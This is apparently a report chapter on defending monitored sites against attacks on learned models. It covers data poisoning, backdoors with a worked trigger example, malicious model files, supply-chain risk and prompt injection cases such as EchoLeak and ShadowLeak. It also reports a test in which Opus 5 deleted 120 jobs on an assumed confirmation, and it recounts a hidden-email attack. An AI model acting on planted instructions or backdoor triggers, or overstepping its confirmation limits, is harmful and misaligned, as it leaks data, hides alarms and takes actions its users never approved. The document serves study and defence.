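An attacker must also falsify any independent measurement that operators can check. The measurement is independent only if it reaches operators by a route that avoids the compromised controller, so adding another level gauge to the same controller provides little protection. Separate wiring does not help if the attacker can tamper with the gauge itself, or if both gauges share a calibration fault.

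The choice of reading matters too, since Erba and colleagues reduced recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only four of the 82 readings. Operators should compare the independent reading with the one it checks instead of feeding both into a large model, because a single reading that is wrong by half its range adds only 0.25/82, or 0.003, to a reconstruction error averaged over 82 sensors.

As with staff monitoring, freezing the baseline of a detector that monitors machinery prevents slow manipulation from becoming normal, but new pumps, worn parts and changes of season then cause false alarms. A plant that has to retrain can keep the old model and test both on a stored set of known attacks before it switches. The test will show whether the new model is worse at detecting those attacks, but not whether it misses attacks outside the set.

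Fixed safety limits shut down equipment when a reading crosses a set value, whatever the learned model's output. They are the main reason the corrupted forecasts in the Idaho study would probably not have damaged the reactor. They don't detect theft, wasted output or gradual wear that stays within the limits, and they fail if they rely on a sensor that the attacker controls. An attacker who only wants to stop production can also exploit them by falsifying a reading so that the safety system shuts down a plant that is working normally.

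## Corrupted training data, backdoors and suppliers

Evasion works against honestly trained models. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or process, so the model is already faulty when the site receives it. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, fail in one particular case, or contain a backdoor.

Lowering general accuracy is the crudest aim and the easiest to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage by training matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text. They compared perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

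Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the share of poisoned data, and C and a are fitted constants. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changed smoothly with ε, the exponent a would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage. Both constants changed with model size and training time, so a test on a small model does not show how much poisoning would damage a large one.

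Poisoning aimed at one case leaves the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. An attacker who plans to arrive in a certain white van could add pictures of it, labelled as a regular delivery vehicle, to the training data for a gate camera's model. The model would still classify other vehicles correctly, so only a test with that van would reveal the problem.

A backdoor works for any input that contains the trigger, so the attacker can decide later who will use it, and when.

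### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a supplier trains a fence camera on eight clips, each reduced to two measurements. The first is how upright the moving shape is, from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if the shape carries an orange square and 0 otherwise. An attacker has added clips 7 and 8, which show people but have false labels.

| Clip | Upright outline | Orange square | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
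| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Person |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | Person |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | Person |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | No person |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | No person |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | No person |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | No person |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | No person |

The model raises an alarm if this score is above zero:

score = 10 × outline + w × square − 5

With w = 0, the model classifies the six honest clips correctly but gives clips 7 and 8 scores of 4 and 3, which contradict their labels. Training corrects each weight in proportion to the measurement it multiplies. The honest clips all have 0 for the square, so they have no effect on w, and the two poisoned clips push it down unopposed. At w = −6 their scores are −2 and −3, and the model fits all eight labels. (In practice, training would also shift the other two numbers a little.)

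A person who wears the square can now cross without an alarm. Everyone else's score is unchanged, because w is multiplied by zero. An acceptance test on 1,000 clips without orange squares would therefore give the clean and backdoored models the same accuracy. Even if one clip in 10,000 showed a person with such a square, the test would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Missing that person would lower the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which a tester would reasonably put down to chance.

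Real networks receive pixels instead of a ready-made measurement for orange squares, but they can learn to recognise an orange square from those pixels. A backdoor also has practical advantages for an intruder over the adversarial clothing described earlier, because the attacker chooses the trigger before training. The trigger can be a plain object that looks much the same from every angle, and the model can learn to respond to it in any light.

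### How much poison a language model needs

Many researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

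The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The backdoor made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This result matters more to a protected site than the one for training from scratch, because a site is far more likely to pay for fine-tuning. The site can't count on a large clean dataset to dilute a few bad examples.

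The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which requires no judgement about context and which users would notice immediately. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

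Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in a follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three models, then used only clean data to train each model further into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could occur naturally on the target's computers, and the other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

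| Parameters | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a model that did so on only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. An 8% rate is still serious for an agent in daily use, but most attempts would not produce the command. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Before the later training, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when clean, and the finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

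These experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish study. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, success in the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4%, based on a single training run. So the more complex behaviour seems to need much more poison. They didn't repeat this test with the file path, which was a far more effective trigger, so the minimum for it is unknown.

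It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Attack success rose steadily with model size in this study, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, when they trained models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a rare trigger, because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger.

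### The supply chain of a model

A protected site rarely trains a model from nothing. It usually buys a product that several organisations helped to build.

| Link in the chain | What an attacker there could do | What the site can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Plant pictures or text before a developer collects them | Ask for a list of sources and collection dates |
| Base model | Insert a backdoor that later training leaves in place | Get the model directly from its developer |
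| Fine-tuning contractor | Mislabel the site's own examples | Have someone else check the labels |
| Model file | Swap the file, or hide a program in it | Check its signature, and accept only formats that cannot hold code |
| Software libraries | Run malicious code during training or use | Install fixed, reviewed versions from a private copy |
| Updates | Replace a tested model with an untested one | Repeat the tests, and keep the old version |
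| Cloud host | Change, observe or withdraw the model | Run a copy on site |

Attackers can poison public training data without breaking into a system. *LAION-400M*, a well-known dataset for training image models, lists the web addresses of pictures instead of storing them. Someone who buys an expired address can therefore change what later users download. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), attackers could poison 0.01% of the dataset (around 40,000 pictures) this way for about $60.

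Text can enter through public comment sections. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page ends up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the developers' filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages, which is possible with automation. The true figure is probably higher, because some sites moderate comments or require registration. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route because the crawlers do not collect their text.

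A fine-tuning contractor is probably more dangerous to a particular site than someone who poisons training data on the web. The contractor knows the customer, the purpose and often the camera positions, and handles a dataset small enough for a few dozen false labels to matter, while someone poisoning web data can't know which organisations will eventually use the model. However, the site can vet the contractor's staff.

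### Programs hidden in model files

A model file should contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But many developers save models in pickle, a format of the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include an instruction to run a program. Opening the file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer before the model has processed any input.

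In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, though some may have been researchers' experiments. One model opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer that loaded it. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two models on the site whose damaged files made its checking tool fail but still ran malicious code.

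Attackers have also spread malicious code through software libraries. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also received a malicious package that copied files and access keys from their computers. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into releases of the Ultralytics library, which many developers use to run YOLO detectors like those in the clothing experiments. The first malicious releases came out through the project's own publishing system, so downloading from the official source gave no protection.

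Code hidden in a model file can read other files, attack other machines or switch off the alarm server, even if nobody ever uses the model. A site can remove it by storing the model in a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their descriptions. A backdoor in the weights can only change the model's outputs, but it survives this conversion because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. No virus scanner will recognise it, for the same reason.

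As a demonstration in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of a public language model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

Researchers have found malicious files and libraries many times, but there seems to be no public report of a backdoor in a model's weights being used against a protected site. Such attacks may be rare, or they may have gone unnoticed. Ordinary security tools look for traces left by malicious code, and altered weights do not leave these traces.

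### The supplier's continuing power

A supplier that hosts the model can change or withdraw it at any time without breaking into anything. If the site runs its own fixed copy, the supplier can influence it only through what it trained into the model and what it puts into the next version. That influence can be secret or open, as when a supplier openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks.

In 2026 two American courts considered how much of a threat this is. Anthropic had supplied its language model Claude to the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in the court papers). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

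In a memorandum, the department argued that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. It also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. The department later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer said in court in May that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might impose new limits. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

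On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies on evidence the government did not dispute. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the deployed models, which do not change by themselves. Each new version was a complete replacement, and the department and its cloud providers tested it before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that the law in question concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

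On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might not work when needed. The majority also pointed to Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved those problems, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on this reading, a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent.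 The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The September ruling still stands, so defence contractors have to comply with that designation despite the California decision.

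As far as the published accounts show, neither court relied on evidence of an actual backdoor. Lin noted that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. The orange-square example suggests one reason, since a backdoored model will pass a test that never includes the trigger. But this limit of testing applies to every supplier, and Lin observed that many defence technology companies could slip unwanted functions into an update unnoticed.

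The dispute also shows how quickly a site can lose a model. On 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, refused a request to authorise a Claude model. Within a week the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. A site that relies on one supplier's model needs a way to operate without it in case an attacker, a bankruptcy or a government cuts off access.

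### Records, signatures and filters

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. It stops someone from swapping the model on a maintenance laptop, but it does not reveal whether the model was poisoned before it was signed. The Ultralytics incident shows that a compromised publishing system will also approve malicious releases along with genuine ones.

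A provenance record lists where the data came from, who labelled them, which base model and libraries the developer used, and who changed the model afterwards. It can contain false entries, and it does not detect poisoned data. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. If a contractor turns out to have falsified labels, a site can use good records to find every model trained on those labels. Without records, it may have to replace all its models.

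Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 25,000. Filters also catch some kinds of poison more easily than others. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the backdoor in sample conversations, which a filter might recognise by their format, with ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. The prose was harder to filter and also worked far better, with 92.7% success against 3.2% for the file path. Graf and colleagues found that having another model rewrite the training text removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

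A site is more likely to catch poisoning in its own data, because two people can independently check the labels on 5,000 pictures, which nobody can do for billions of web pages. The checkers would catch clips 7 and 8 in the example, where the labels are plainly wrong, but could miss poisoned pictures that have correct labels.

### Searching for a backdoor

Many backdoor scanners use trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest change that makes a model give the same output for many different inputs. If adding one small square turns every picture of a person into "no person", the scanner reports a likely backdoor. This method works poorly on triggers that are large or spread out, such as a writing style. It can also raise false alarms on clean detectors, because small adversarial patches can fool them too.

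In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that detects backdoors in language models. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat parts of its training data and searches them for triggers. It needs access to the model's weights and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that makes an agent write a different harmful command for each computer would be harder to detect.

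In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. One construction, which works for any classifier, builds a check for a digital signature into the model. The attacker makes tiny changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives the output the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find a case where the model misbehaves, but someone who examines the model's internals might find the check.

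Another construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain well-studied mathematical problems, similar to those behind modern cryptography. They do not establish that the much deeper networks in cameras and language models can hide backdoors equally well, but they give no reason to assume that those networks cannot.

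An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the trigger rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and both failed when it depended on a cryptographically hard rule.

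Kaneko's defender needs the model's weights and a set of inputs known to set off the backdoor. A site is unlikely to have such inputs before an attack. In one set of experiments, a trigger inversion tool could label the inputs instead, but the defender then needed more examples as the trigger became more complex. The result is therefore more useful for investigating a backdoor after an incident than for approving a new model.

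### Retraining and containment

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, it slowly and unevenly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German. The command-running backdoor survived three stages of clean training almost intact. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can withstand the usual training method. A site that retrains a suspect model therefore can't tell from ordinary tests whether it has removed a backdoor. Training a new model from a trusted starting point, on checked data, is safer but costs more.

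Two other remedies do not require anyone to detect the backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data, using random numbers that the customer provided. This is expensive, and it does not help a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the procedure. The site could instead add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the site knows roughly how large the trigger is, and noise strong enough to hide an orange square would also make the person unrecognisable.

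Because clean data can't be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit what a model can do. If an agent can run only approved commands, inside an isolated part of the computer, a backdoor that triggers other commands will have little effect. The buried cable described earlier plays a similar role at a fence, because it can raise the alarm without the camera.

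## Hidden instructions to language models and agents

The agents in the poisoning experiments ran an attacker's command because someone had corrupted their training text. An attacker can sometimes get the same result from a model trained on uncorrupted text by sending it an email with planted instructions. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the training data, the weights or the network.

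A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. An assistant that summarises maintenance reports receives the developer's instructions, the engineer's request and the report itself as one sequence of tokens. Suppose a contractor writes in a report that whoever summarises it should list a valve inspection as complete. The engineer wants the model to treat this instruction as text to summarise, but the model has no separate input for such text, and it has learned in training that people usually want it to follow such instructions.

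*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with an older flaw in how programs use databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless programs ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database can never treat the contents as a command. Developers of language models can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and they only make the model less likely to follow those instructions.

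A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose the chance that a model obeys a planted instruction depends on a score s:

P(obey) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

If training has lowered the score for a crude instruction to −6.9, the model follows it 0.1% of the time. If an attacker finds wording that raises the score by 3, the model follows it 2% of the time. The attacker searches for that wording in the same way as in an evasion attack, but changes words instead of pixels. A database that receives commands and contents separately never executes the contents as commands, whatever the attacker writes.

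### Who writes the instruction

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A contractor with an account on a site's help assistant might word a request so that the assistant reveals a restricted manual. The contractor has to log in first, and benefits only if the assistant has permissions that the contractor lacks.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, maintenance report, web page, security log or other text that the model later reads while working for an innocent user. The attacker needs no account because the model acts with the permissions its operator gave it.

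Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in content that agents process, seem to be harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two figures come from different attacks, so the comparison is inexact.

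### An assistant with three powers

Consider an engineer at a utility whose assistant can read outside mail, search internal files and send messages.

1. An attacker sends an email that looks like a supplier's routine question. It has no attachment and no malicious link, so the mail scanner lets it through. The text asks whoever handles the message to find the camera maintenance schedule and include it in the reply.
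2. The next morning, the engineer asks the assistant to deal with any questions from suppliers, and the assistant reads the email.
3. The assistant searches for the schedule. The file server checks the engineer's permissions and allows the search.
4. The assistant replies to the attacker with the schedule.

The attacker has obtained an internal document without breaking into anything. The network's records show an authorised employee opening a file and answering an email.

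*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Removing any one of the three stops the theft described above, but the attacker may still be able to do other things.

| Power removed | What the attacker loses | What may still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside mail | The direct route to the model | Planting text in a shared document or a web page that the assistant reads |
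| Searching internal files | Access to those files | Stealing what is in the mailbox, or sending messages in the engineer's name |
| Sending messages | The route out | Misleading the engineer with a false summary |

An assistant's ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because any feature that contacts an outside computer provides it. Even an assistant that can only display images from the web may leak a password if the password is included in an image's address.

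### EchoLeak and later cases

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single outside email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak internal data (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The email read like ordinary business correspondence. When an employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer loaded the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything.

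Microsoft already had three relevant protections: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses from which the display could load content. Aim Security found a way past all three and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies published the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that it worked against a product in use, but Microsoft knew of no attack on any customer.

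Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made the tool collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to the attacker, and this worked in every repeated test. The data left from the service's computers, so a company watching its own outgoing traffic might find no trace of the theft.

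In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Their methods included attacking Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, and poisoning an agent's memory.

The best-documented case from 2026 comes from a controlled setting, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful attack on this assistant. Following instructions planted in a fake marketing email, it marked a message about a critical contract deadline as read and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary that omitted it. No data left the mailbox, so a ban on outgoing messages would not have stopped the attack.

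### Alarms, approvals and tools

The same attack would be more serious if the assistant sorted security alarms instead of email. An attacker could get an alarm closed or moved to the bottom of the list while the operator read a reassuring summary.

Intruders can plant text in security logs without logging in, because the logs record what outsiders do. A failed login may leave the attempted username, and a web server may record the requested URL and the browser's self-reported name. Suspicious behaviour helps the intruder because it makes the model more likely to examine the entry. If the text leads the model to classify the intruder's activity as a planned test, operators who see only the entries the model selects will miss it. Measured success rates for attacks on log-reading models are hard to find, and the competition's email scenario is the closest large-scale evidence.

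Some of the competition's scenarios involved agents that review proposed software changes, with the attacker's text in places such as the description of the change. Authors normally can't approve their own changes, but if a model that can approve changes follows instructions in the description, the author can in effect approve the change through the model.

An agent that operates tools may run commands, alter records or adjust equipment. David C advises designers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. An attacker gains much more from this access than from wearing a patterned jacket to evade a camera. The attacker gains even more if one assistant serves several departments through a single account, because the attacker then gets more permissions than any single user has.

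Users can't rely on the model's reply to reveal an attack. When attackers in the competition got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action, about 53% of those attacks also passed the tests of its final reply, which always included one for concealment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 24%. Most agents keep a record of the tools they used, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to check effectively.

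### How often attacks succeed

The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of its 37 scenarios. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that an outsider rarely has. But each attack had only one turn, so participants could not adjust a message after seeing how the agent reacted to the previous one. Staff from several of the companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, although the competition hid the models' names from participants.

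In July 2026 Anthropic published newer results for Claude Opus 5, some from its own tests and some from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. The Opus 5 figures below are for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Model and task | Attempts | Added safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, joint benchmark | 1 | None | 0.2% |
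| Opus 5, joint benchmark | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, joint benchmark | 1 | Any in the public service | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, joint benchmark | 15 | Any in the public service | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | None | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Probes that inspect incoming text | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
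| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | None | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Probes, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions | 0 |

A developer benefits when such comparisons favour its new model, and some of the tests may overstate the model's resistance to attack. The benchmark uses attacks that worked on many models, not attacks designed for Opus 5. In the coding test, an automated attacker practised on earlier models before its attacks were tried on Opus 5. A competition in which people attack Opus 5 directly had not yet begun. The improvement is still large. Without safeguards, the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browsing attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every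 injection test it includes.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. To know how its own assistant will perform, a site has to test it with the tools and documents it will have.

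### Repeated attempts

Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Ten attempts give about 10%, and 300 give 95%. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% still leaves about 10% after 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the assistant at one site in 100 always follows the instructions hidden in a certain email, and the assistants at the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the email 100 times to one randomly chosen site still gives only a 1% chance of at least one success. Most cases lie between this example and full independence. If each scenario has its own fixed success rate, applying the formula to the average rate can overstate the chance of at least one success but never understate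 it.

The published results fit this pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from tests Anthropic ran in July without added Claude safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
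| GPT-5.6 Sol, joint benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The last row is an extreme case, because every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of attempts worked in that scenario, while the other 13 withstood all 200 attempts each. The average of 0.54% describes none of them. Whether a site's own assistant resembles the weak scenario or the other 13 matters more than the average.

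The outcomes of repeated attacks can also be correlated in a way that helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who can practise on the same model elsewhere may therefore start with an attack that has about a 50% chance of working, rather than 1%.

Detection limits the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the site notices 5% of the failures and then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, even if they keep trying indefinitely. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use because failed tool calls may show that someone is refining an attack.

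### Training and filtering

Developers can train a model to put its user's instructions ahead of anything in the documents it reads. Such training probably explains much of the difference in how well models resist hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between general ability and resistance, and concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model with public weights, had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

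Training of this kind adds no operating costs for the site, but the site depends on the developer to do it. An isolated facility is at a disadvantage because it has to run its own copy of a model. The easiest models to run this way are those with public weights, which were generally less resistant in the competition than the Claude and GPT families.

Filters inspect text before the model acts on it, and their benefit varies widely. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In the July coding tests, probes cut the rate for Opus 5 by about two-thirds. For Claude Mythos 5, they cut it only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

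David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products whose sellers say they can stop prompt injection altogether. Published defences with reported attack success rates of 0% have later failed against adaptive attacks. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of the 4,000 documents a site receives each day would also leave staff to review 20 harmless documents a day or work without them.

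### Human approval

A person can approve each important action before it happens. This works best if the person sees the actual details of the action, such as the recipient and the attached file, instead of the model's description of it. In the utility example, the engineer would see that the camera schedule was about to go to an outside address.

Software outside the model has to enforce user approval. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, which involved no attacker, Opus 5 was reminded to get the user's explicit confirmation before deleting anything. It reasoned that an earlier request to clean up counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. If the delete function had required the user to press a button first, the model could not have run it without that approval.

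At 20 seconds each, 200 approvals a day take more than an hour, and the people giving them may become careless, as operators do after too many nuisance alarms. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send data outside the organisation keeps the number manageable.

### Limiting what the model can do

A site can avoid dangerous combinations of powers. David C favours a rule, from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do. It couldn't search the engineer's files, so the attack in the example would fail however the attacker worded it.

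Keeping outside messages away from an assistant can make it less useful. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from drawing on such messages in some situations, and Reddy and Gujral note that it may then ignore relevant information. An organisation could instead run two assistants, one that reads outside mail and another that searches internal files. But employees who copy text from the first into the second would also copy any instructions planted in it.

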